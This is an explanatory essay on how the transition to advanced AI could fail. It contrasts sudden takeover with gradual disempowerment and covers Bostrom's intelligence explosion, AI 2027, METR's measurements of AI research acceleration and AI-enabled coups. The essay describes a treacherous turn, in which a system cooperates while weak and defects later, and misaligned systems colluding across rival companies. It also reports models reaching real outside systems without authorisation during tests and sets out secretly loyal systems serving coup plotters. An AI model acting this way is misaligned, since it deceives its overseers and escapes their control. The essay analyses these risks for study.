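# Pivotal moments or structural drift in how the transition to advanced AI could go wrong

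## Two kinds of failure story and what separates them

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems lead to human extinction or to a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Nobody has observed such an outcome, so people who study it reason largely from scenarios, which fall into two broad kinds. Some involve one decisive event, while in others humans lose influence or damage builds up over years or decades without one.

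In the first kind of failure story, a company trains a system that is far more capable than its engineers realise. Within a few weeks the system has copied itself to outside computers, gained control of weapons and power supplies, and put itself beyond any government's control. A few people could bring about much the same result with AI systems that obey them. Either case would be a *decisive takeover*, a short sequence of events in which AI systems, or a few people using them, gain control that others cannot reverse.

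In the second kind, firms hand work to AI systems because their competitors have done so and charge less, and ministries then do the same. Each step is legal, and most save money. After some decades people still vote and own things, but their votes and purchases no longer affect anything important, and they cannot regain that influence. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that this step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, as AI replaces human participation, could happen without any single transformative advance in what AI can do.

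The two stories differ most obviously in how fast the harm arrives. How much the outcome depends on particular choices is a separate question, but people tend to run the two together, because a sudden failure seems like something one brave person could have prevented on the day, while a slow one seems unstoppable. A sudden failure can in fact be one that no particular choice would have prevented, and a slow one can depend on a few specific decisions.

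### What makes a catastrophe existential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in this sense in 2002. His later definition, which Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* presents alongside others, covers the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" and any permanent, drastic destruction of that life's potential. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down. Extinction can therefore count as the catastrophe only if it is premature.

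*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) defines existential risks more briefly, as risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In a talk the year before, Ord (2019) described three forms this destruction could take: extinction; a world in ruins, where civilisation has collapsed and can never recover; and a world in chains, under a totalitarian regime that keeps itself in power indefinitely. A war that killed a billion people would not count as an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

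Gradual stories have particular trouble meeting this bar because nobody has to die in them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat permanent disempowerment as an endpoint alongside extinction and irreversible collapse, and allow that people might live through it in material comfort. But they count the loss of human influence as existential only when it is permanent and no realistic means of restoring that influence remains. People who hand decisions to machines may still be able to overrule the machines, replace them or revise the whole arrangement. So anyone who argues that it would be an existential catastrophe for AI systems to run most of the economy must also explain why people could not take back control.

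### Ord's decisive moment and Kasirzadeh's reply

Ord holds that an existential catastrophe must happen at a particular moment. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) described existential catastrophes as terrible events and gave an asteroid strike as an example. Ord later made this view explicit in a 2020 passage, quoted in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024). He takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events" that is bad in total. He adds that a true existential catastrophe must by its very nature be "the decisive moment of human history", the point at which humanity failed.

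Kasirzadeh regards this as the conventional view and compares two hypotheses. On the *decisive* hypothesis, the risk from superintelligent AI is that abrupt, large-scale events cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, the risk is that a series of smaller disruptions builds up and weakens society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". In her scenario, set in 2040, the trigger is a cyberattack on power grids.

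That trigger distinguishes the accumulative path, which ends in visible ruin, from gradual disempowerment, which needs no collapse. A society being disempowered could be rich and orderly throughout. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) groups both under gradual loss of control, which can obscure the difference.

Ord and Kasirzadeh disagree less than the quotations suggest. In passages that Convergence Analysis collects, Ord allows that present actions might lock in a climate disaster (make it almost certain) long before its effects arrive, and he would date the catastrophe to when those actions were taken. For delayed harms, his probability estimates refer to the *point of no return*, after which no available action could prevent the bad outcome, whether or not anyone notices. By this definition, even a very slow decline has a decisive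 moment. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom Convergence Analysis also quotes, described a world that goes wrong without any discrete point at which people agree that it has.

The remaining dispute is about causes. If the final event is the main cause of a catastrophe, then avoiding the catastrophe is mostly a matter of preventing that event. Kasirzadeh thinks the final event may be modest, and that it brings down a civilisation only because earlier damage has left that civilisation fragile. Whether AI will make societies that fragile is an empirical question, and the answer doesn't depend on how "catastrophe" is defined.

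### Accidents, misuse and structure

The word "structural" came into this debate from a different source, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They criticized the habit of sorting AI risks into two categories, misuse and accidents. *Misuse* is the unethical use of AI, most clearly when it is malicious, such as faking videos to cause political disruption. *Accidents* are harms from systems behaving in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last link in the causal chain, the bad user or the faulty machine. They added a third perspective, *structure*, which covers the environment and incentives under which people build and use a technology.

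Their historical example is the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's interlocking railway schedules forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis of largely defensive decisions into a general war. Historians and political scientists still argue about how much the railways mattered. If this interpretation is right, the railways contributed to the war even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them.

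Uber's fatal self-driving crash in 2018 was a smaller failure of the same kind. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. They found that engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an over-sensitive system would make their car look bad compared with competitors' cars. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. More capable engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressure.

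The two perspectives differ on how much the risk would change if one person had acted differently. In the first, stopping the malicious user or making the engineer more careful would reduce the chance of harm a good deal. The second emphasises *structural causes*, which are lasting conditions, such as competition between firms or states, that make an outcome more likely whoever makes the decisions. Where these dominate, changing one agent's behaviour has little effect on the risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow off.

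In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Whittlestone warns against asking what share of AI risk is "structural", because structure is a way of looking at a risk that also applies to accidents and misuse. Uber's crash, for example, involved both poor judgment and bad incentives. People also use the word more loosely. In a comment on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah took it to suggest that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. This claim about blame does not follow from the counterfactual, since Uber's engineers could be to blame for a crash that other engineers in their place would also have caused.

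### Speed and contingency

*Contingency* is how much an outcome would have changed if some earlier event or choice had been different. It is separate from speed. The mobilisations of 1914, for example, were fast but, if the railway interpretation is right, structural.

It seems best to let "sudden" and "gradual" describe the process that removes people's ability to recover, whatever the speed of the final collapse. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share indices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, and almost $1 trillion of market value vanished on the way down. Chin uses the crash as a precedent for *gradual* loss of control, because the automated trading that made it possible took years to spread. Kasirzadeh's accumulative path also has a long build-up and a quick end.

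Sorting failure stories by speed and contingency gives four cases. The grid is this report's own, not one from the literature, and both speed and contingency are matters of degree.

| | Contingent: particular choices decide the outcome | Structural: lasting conditions push towards the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** | A coup that one insider could have stopped | A takeover that follows whoever wins a race |
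| **Gradual** | An early technical standard that later binds everyone | Competition that replaces human labour everywhere |

For the coup, suppose a few officials plan to seize power with military AI systems and need a credential that one engineer holds. A close parallel occurred on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo against American warships and the political officer consented. According to Ord, their agreement would have been enough on any of the other three submarines in the group, but B-59 happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused.

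In a race where five developers are all dropping the same safety checks to stay ahead, a takeover may come within weeks of one developer's success, but replacing the head of the leading company changes only whose system carries it out. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary whom Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote, reasoned similarly about autonomous weapons, saying that America would pursue them if its adversaries did and it found itself at a disadvantage.

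People most often forget that a failure can be both gradual and contingent. For example, the first popular protocol for payments between AI agents might give humans no way to cancel a transaction. Its designers might have decided this in an afternoon, for convenience, when they could easily have chosen otherwise. Twenty years later, every bank might depend on it. It is hard to find a similar decision behind the replacement of human labour. Whittlestone describes stories in which competent people without ill intent gradually hand control to AI systems because they cannot otherwise stay economically and militarily competitive. Persuading one firm to keep its human staff would send its customers to a competitor.

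Gradual outcomes are still not inevitable, because groups can change structures that a lone objector can't. In 1974 scientists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals common in refrigerators and air conditioners, might destroy the ozone layer. One manufacturer could not have solved the problem by ending its own production. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase out such chemicals, and it entered into force in 1989.

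Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. The objection has force, but it fits some authors better than others. Kasirzadeh's graph of accumulating damage includes local recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues write that humanity can still navigate the risk by moderating AI's influence and strengthening people's. The "slow and irrevocable decline" that Jedlička quotes is Krook's prediction. Even if resistance is likely, it may fail or come too late. But anyone who calls the slow outcome inevitable needs to explain why the opposition would lose.

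One good decision cannot always prevent a sudden outcome. Chin's precedent for sudden loss of control is the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973, in which the military overthrew President Salvador Allende, leading to seventeen years of dictatorship. Six months earlier, Allende's coalition had raised its share of the congressional vote to 44 per cent, but he could do little to prevent the military from defecting. He probably could not have stopped the coup, though perhaps some general could have.

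Even Arkhipov's refusal is weaker evidence for the power of single decisions than it seems. It stopped one launch, but both sides still had nuclear weapons and commanders who might misread the next crisis. Similarly, an insider might foil one AI-assisted coup while the tools for another remain in place. If, hypothetically, each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeded would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The eventual outcome is therefore much less contingent than the result of any single attempt.

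### Who tells which story, and what follows for money and people

Accounts of sudden catastrophe have long dominated writing on existential risk from AI. Jedlička lists Bostrom, Ord, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Joseph Carlsmith among those who have written them, and contrasts their accounts with recent gradual ones. Kasirzadeh connects prominent proponents of the decisive view with effective altruism and longtermism, movements that many researchers on AI's social harms distrust or consider irrelevant. The divide was clear in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, distinguished his worries from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not think were "existentially serious". Under the accumulative hypothesis, that contrast fails because the catastrophe grows out of ordinary social harms.

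Differences in values seem to explain little of the wider disagreement about existential risk. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break down arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, and the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs. The disagreements came mainly from forecasts and from beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about matters such as how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. Podcast guests are an unusual sample, and the disagreement between optimists and pessimists is not the same as the one over whether failure would be sudden or gradual. Still, speed and recoverability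 are central to both disagreements, and evidence can bear on them.

A person's choice of story affects where they see *leverage*, meaning how much a given amount of effort at a given time changes the probability of a good outcome. AI companies' testing already leans towards the sudden story. According to Chin, leading developers typically assess whether their models could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or a sudden loss of control, but they don't usually assess gradual loss of control. This omission may not be careless, because the hazard in the gradual case is a system that does many useful jobs well, which is what customers pay for. Chin therefore expects much of the work to happen downstream, in managing how society adopts the systems and meeting the needs of people who lose their livelihoods.

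Kasirzadeh proposes combining central oversight of advanced AI development, similar to nuclear non-proliferation, with a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors for accumulating harms. She also wants research on how social harms compound to get as much attention as research on how a superintelligent system might fail. Research on compounding harms would need people with different expertise. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed in 2019 that people worried about misuse looked to experts in fields such as biotechnology, while those worried about accidents looked to machine-learning engineers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to join these experts, since many spend their careers studying how wars or segregation come about without anyone necessarily wanting them. Outside economics, few had yet given AI much attention.

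## Sudden takeover by AI systems or by people who control them

The sudden scenario is more specific than the gradual one, so it is easier to check. For AI systems themselves to take over, five things have to happen. First, AI systems automate most AI research. Second, their capabilities then grow very fast. Third, at least one system has goals that its developers neither intended nor noticed. Fourth, that system, perhaps with copies of itself, gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Fifth, it uses that lead to do something people cannot reverse. Doubt about any one step is a reason to doubt the conclusion, but the steps aren't independent, because fast growth makes a large lead more likely and leaves less time to notice bad goals.

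### Bostrom's argument

Nick Bostrom set out this argument at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). He started from a simple relation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The effort grows slowly while human engineers supply it. After a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of the effort itself, so each improvement increases the effort that goes into the next. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and growth is linear. Much of the dispute about an "intelligence explosion" is therefore about whether research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it.

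Bostrom distinguished fast takeoffs (minutes to days) from moderate ones (months or years) and slow ones (decades or more). He expected a fast takeoff to leave one project far ahead of the rest, because competing projects are rarely within days of each other.

A system that far ahead would be harmless if its goals matched people's. Bostrom gave two reasons not to count on this. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and very different goals call for similar means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. A system with the wrong goal would also have a reason to cooperate while it was weak, because its developers could still change it, and it would stop cooperating once they could not. Bostrom called this the *treacherous turn* and wrote that people would then be unable to change their fate.

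### Two current versions and where they put the decision

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relies less on any particular sequence of events. Engineers grow modern AI systems rather than design them, by adjusting billions of numbers until the system performs well. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will pursue once it has options it lacked in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave humans a taste for energy-rich food, but humans later invented sweeteners with almost no energy. They don't claim to know how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, and compare our position to that of a novice playing a strong chess program, who can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win.

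Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the choice that matters comes before any takeover begins, when people decide whether to build a superintelligence at all. In their view, engineers can learn from their mistakes while AI is too weak to kill everyone. Once it is strong enough, the methods they developed on weaker systems have to work the first time, much as a space probe has to work after launch, when nobody can reach it to repair it.

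*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, puts the decision later. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research during 2027, with a Chinese rival about two months behind. By September its newest system makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Researchers then find evidence that the system is misaligned, and someone leaks their memo. In October a committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to continue. If they do, AI systems kill nearly everyone in 2030. If they slow down and rebuild the system so that people can inspect it, humans keep control, although a very small group holds most of it.

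In the bad ending, the deaths come about three years after the decision, and people lose the ability to change course long before they realise they have lost it. By Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning, the good ending is too hopeful because engineers would have to align a system smarter than themselves within months.

The committee's choice looks highly contingent, since a couple of members could change it. But the rival limits what the choice can achieve. With a two-month lead and no agreement with China, OpenBrain can pause for about two months before it falls behind. The same lead that might let a system or its owners dominate everyone else is also the time available for being careful. (Some researchers concluded that a careful project should use its lead for a "pivotal act", one step that stops anyone else from building dangerous AI.)

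### How much AI is speeding up AI research

In 2025, automated AI research was mostly a forecast, but there are now some measurements. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, placed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, a leading developer, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

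The estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analysis methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would make the later rise look steeper, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

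METR's evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute (the computation used to train models) did not explain the change. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders have to take part of the case on trust.

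If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explained why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Capabilities grow through more training compute and better algorithms, and researchers mainly affect the algorithms. Cotra estimated that algorithmic progress would have to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) provides figures that lead to a similar result. It estimates that training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year, and that better training algorithms and later refinements each add another threefold. Measured in logarithms, algorithms and refinements together account for 59% of the growth. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, they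 must improve *m* times as fast to double the total, where 0.59*m* + 0.41 = 2, so *m* is about 2.7. That is close to the tripling of algorithmic progress that *AI 2027* describes for January 2027.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumed that labour and experiments matter about equally, which implies that research output grows with the square root of labour. Allowing for uncertainty, she took algorithmic progress to be two to three times as fast, which would require four to nine times as much labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so she settled on roughly ten times as much labour, meaning that each researcher does ten days' work in a day. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

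The need for experiments is also the main objection to this step. If labour and compute can replace each other less easily than Cotra assumed, extra labour soon stops helping. A reader of an analysis by Thomas Kwa, another METR researcher, worked through a strict case in which half of a researcher's time goes on work other than coding, and coding cannot substitute for any of it. Even infinitely fast coding would then at most double the researcher's output. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept a version of the point for science in general. They expect the largest gains in fields such as mathematics that can advance through reasoning or simulation, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development.

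METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This partly answers the objection, but a bottleneck might not appear until researchers are thirty times faster, and most of the tasks METR measured have clear right answers. The finding does seem to rule out the view that experiments already cancel any benefit from automation.

Well-informed people made quite different forecasts about AI in November 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had earlier put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers were at most a couple of years away. He expected systems at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. Two weeks later he hosted a discussion between Kokotajlo and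 the researcher Ege Erdil. Patel's summary, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Patel bases his case on AI's rapid progress in fields where answers are easy to verify, and he thinks AI research is enough like them. When readers objected that they saw no such progress in their own jobs, he partly agreed, writing in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less useful at work. Erdil had argued in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) that more thinking cannot replace the compute and data that research also needs. Bostrom's formula leaves this disagreement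 about recalcitrance open. Still, 20% is a high probability for an event of this kind, and Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that society needs a plan in either case.

### Hidden goals and warning signs

In this scenario, fast research is dangerous only if some of the resulting systems have goals that their developers would reject. Direct evidence of such goals is harder to get, because a capable system with bad goals might behave the same in tests as one with good goals.

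Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across many situations was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from most other kinds of misalignment.

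METR reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted passages but did neither.

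METR's two assessments are more worrying together than either is alone. In October its reviewers found the models safe mostly because they were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and in November its evaluators found that capabilities were growing about twice as fast as before. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also from November, the reviewers again judged the risk from the July models low, but they thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold for automated research. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress, plausibly because of AI, at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from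 future models.

Many people doubt that a takeover could come without warning. They expect that before any system is able to defeat humanity, weaker ones with similar faults will try something smaller and fail, and people will then take precautions. Some such incidents have already happened, so a takeover would no longer be the first sign of trouble. On 30 September 2026, METR's president told a Senate subcommittee about security incidents caused by AI agents, including one involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face (Painter, 2026, in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

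Even a leading AI developer can overlook a serious incident in its own files for months. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. These were not attempts at takeover. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. The fourth, from January, went unnoticed for about seven months, until Anthropic found it in August while gathering material for METR. A wider search of some 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious.

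Warnings may also become harder to interpret. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. Bostrom gave a more basic reply to the objection. He described developers fixing the visible fault each time a weak system misbehaves, so that the next system behaves better and, over the years, people come to believe that smarter systems are safer. This record would look the same whether developers had corrected the systems' goals or only their behaviour.

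People also need time to respond to a warning. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century running at ten times its actual speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum, and Arkhipov has less than an hour to argue with his captain. Speeding up research tenfold would not make governments decide ten times faster. In one of the endings of *AI 2027*, the committee carries on even though all its members have read about the warning.

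### What a lead is worth

Suppose two developers follow the same path and one is a fixed time behind. If capability doubles every *D* months and the lead is *L* months, the leader is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every 12 months, a three-month lead makes the leader 2^(3/12), or about 1.19, times as capable. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader 2³, or 8, times as capable.

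| Capability doubles every | Ratio with a three-month lead | Ratio with a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.19 | 1.41 |
| 6 months | 1.41 | 2 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 |

A lead of fixed length can therefore become more important over time. Suppose the first doubling in capability takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. With a three-month lead, the leader is 1.19 times as capable as the follower after the first year. Eleven months later, after its fifth doubling, it is 4.8 times as capable, although the follower is still three months behind. The sudden takeover scenario so depends heavily on the speed of growth, and rivals who look close today might not stay close in capability.

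Actual leads are short. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the best publicly available proprietary models with the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a proprietary model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Most of the major open-weight releases he lists since 2024 were two to six months behind when they came out.

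Converting a lag in days into a ratio of capabilities requires a doubling time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures capability by the length of task that a model can complete. It estimates that open models lag by about 4.4 months and that the doubling time for closed models is 5.5 months, which gives a ratio of 1.74. With the same doubling time, Raschka's lags of 93 and 177 days give ratios of about 1.5 and 2.1. So the best closed models can handle tasks perhaps one and a half to two times as long as the best open ones can. This lead is commercially useful but far too small to let anyone dominate the world.

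Yann LeCun thinks this closeness offers lasting protection. In interviews analyzed by Koçak and colleagues, he argues that breakthroughs spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive advantage for long. The record since 2024 supports this claim. He also argues that people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies.

But Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true lead could be longer. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), the industry analyst Dylan Patel discusses why those two firms might soon control most of the world's usable computing power. They can earn more from each chip, so they can outbid everyone else. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute will fall more than three months behind, even if it copies every algorithm. If the leader's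 own models do most of its research, it also no longer has to publish or hire in ways that spread its ideas.

Competition also protects people only if at least one company has aligned AI systems. In the bad ending of *AI 2027*, the Chinese company's AI is misaligned too and makes a deal with its American counterpart. LeCun's argument addresses the risk of one dominant company better than the risk of a fault that all companies share because they train their systems in similar ways.

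It is unclear how large a ratio would be decisive, because nobody knows how a ratio of task lengths converts into a ratio of military power. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for 49 months, from its first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949, and did not use it to take over the world. Discussing this case, Bostrom thought that human governments hold back partly because they fear failure, have moral scruples and have to keep many people in agreement, and that an AI system might have none of these restraints.

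### From a lead to something nobody can undo

A superintelligent system in a data centre still depends on people, who supply electricity, replace broken chips and run the factories that make new ones. A system that killed them too soon would lose what it needs to keep running. Physical industry is also slow, since a chip factory takes years to build. Critics conclude that intelligence alone can't produce a sudden takeover.

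Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system would have no need to hurry. It could earn money, pay or persuade people to work for it, and act only when it no longer needed them. *AI 2027* describes an even more ordinary transition, in which governments, each afraid of losing to the other, invite their AI systems to design factories and robots and then help to build them. By the time the systems turn on people, they have their own economy, built with official permission.

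I think this reply works, but it changes the scenario. The decisive act is still sudden, but the preparation takes a year or more and happens in public. People would have more chances to stop it, and competition between states, a structural cause, would be much of the reason they didn't. Paul Christiano's well-known account of AI failure similarly combines a slow decline with a sudden end. The purely sudden version, in which a system goes from one data centre to control of the world in days, needs some technology that replaces human industry almost at once. Bostrom and Yudkowsky have both suggested advanced nanotechnology. That might be possible, but nobody has shown that it is, and the case for taking the risk seriously does not depend on it.

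### Takeover by people

In the second version, the AI systems do what someone tells them to. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), starting from the fact that seizing power has always taken the cooperation of many people. Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to administer the country, and those people can refuse. AI that can do their jobs would remove this check.

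"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. The first is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. A president might replace soldiers and civil servants, who have sworn to obey the law, with systems that obey him personally. The second is secret loyalty. Someone inside a developer might train systems that appear to serve all users but would favour that person in a crisis, and if these systems helped to train their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. The third is exclusive access. The few people in charge of a leading project might have systems far better at strategy, cyber operations or weapons design than the year-old models available to everyone else.

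Alignment research does not remove the danger of people using AI to seize power, and could increase it, because someone planning a coup would want a perfectly obedient system. Such a coup depends on the planners keeping control of the AI, whereas a takeover by AI systems happens when human control fails.

Some of the conditions for exclusive access already exist in a mild form. The Next Web reports that Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2 that it has no plans to release. METR's assessors had to look at unreleased models to measure Anthropic's current rate of progress. This isn't evidence that anyone intends a coup. But a company's own staff can use systems that outsiders can't examine, and if growth speeds up, the ratios in the table above apply to the gap between the two groups.

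### Coups as coordination problems

Research on ordinary coups helps show what AI would change. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne (2011) counted 457 coup attempts in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*. They defined an attempt as an illegal and open effort by the military or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting executive, and counted it as successful if the plotters held power for at least seven days. By that standard, 227 attempts succeeded, or just under 50%. This figure leaves out plots that people abandoned or the authorities broke up early, so a given plot is much less likely to lead to a new government.

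In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh argued that a coup is a coordination problem among officers, rather than a small battle that the stronger side wins or an election in which officers back the side they prefer. Most officers want above all to avoid a civil war within the army and to avoid being on the losing side, so each tries to work out what the others will do. If they all expect the coup to succeed, they go along with it, and it succeeds. A coup that they all expect to fail will fail, even when many of them dislike the government.

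This is why coup plotters try to seize the radio station. Singh, who interviewed participants in Ghana's many coup attempts, found that they used broadcasts to make it look as if they had already won, so that resistance would seem pointless. Generals' coups succeed more often than those of junior soldiers because generals can shape expectations through meetings and orders, while junior soldiers have to seize the means to do so by force.

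The Soviet coup attempt of August 1991 shows how a takeover can fail. The plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, and they formally commanded overwhelming force. But on the first evening, the state television news showed Boris Yeltsin standing on a tank and denouncing them, so officers could see that the outcome was in doubt. An elite KGB unit did not storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

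A coup's chances can depend heavily on what commanders expect to happen. Suppose it needs ten commanders, each with an 80% chance of going along. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten do is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If they all watch the same broadcast and do the same thing, the chance is 80%, about seven times as high, even though no commander has become more sympathetic to the plotters.

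### When soldiers and officials are no longer needed

If AI systems instead fill all ten posts and obey the plotter, nobody has to guess what the others will do. The broadcast no longer matters much, and there is no commander who might hesitate. Success depends on whether the systems are capable enough and whether anyone else can stop them. We can learn little about this case from the historical success rate of about one in two, because it comes from attempts in which human soldiers could stay in barracks.

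There might also be more attempts. Failed plotters often go to prison or die, and every person they approach might inform on them. Someone who needs only a handful of accomplices is less likely to be betrayed, so a leader who would never have tried a traditional coup might try one with AI.

Physical limits apply here too, because armies still consist mostly of people and software can't occupy a capital. But in Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's account, a plotter needs only enough automated force to defeat or deter the remaining human soldiers. States have strong reasons to automate their forces anyway, as Bob Work's remark about autonomous weapons suggests. A leader already in office may not need robots. He could use AI systems to replace officials who would resign or obstruct him, then dismantle courts and elections step by step, as elected leaders have done without AI.

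Rivals with similar AI offer less protection against a coup than against an AI system trying to take over the world, because a person seizing one country only has to be stronger than domestic opponents. A foreign government with equally good AI may not want to intervene, especially against a nuclear power. This is why national and global takeovers should be treated separately. A coup in one country becomes an existential catastrophe only if the group goes on to dominate other countries or the regime becomes permanent, and further argument is needed to show that either would happen.

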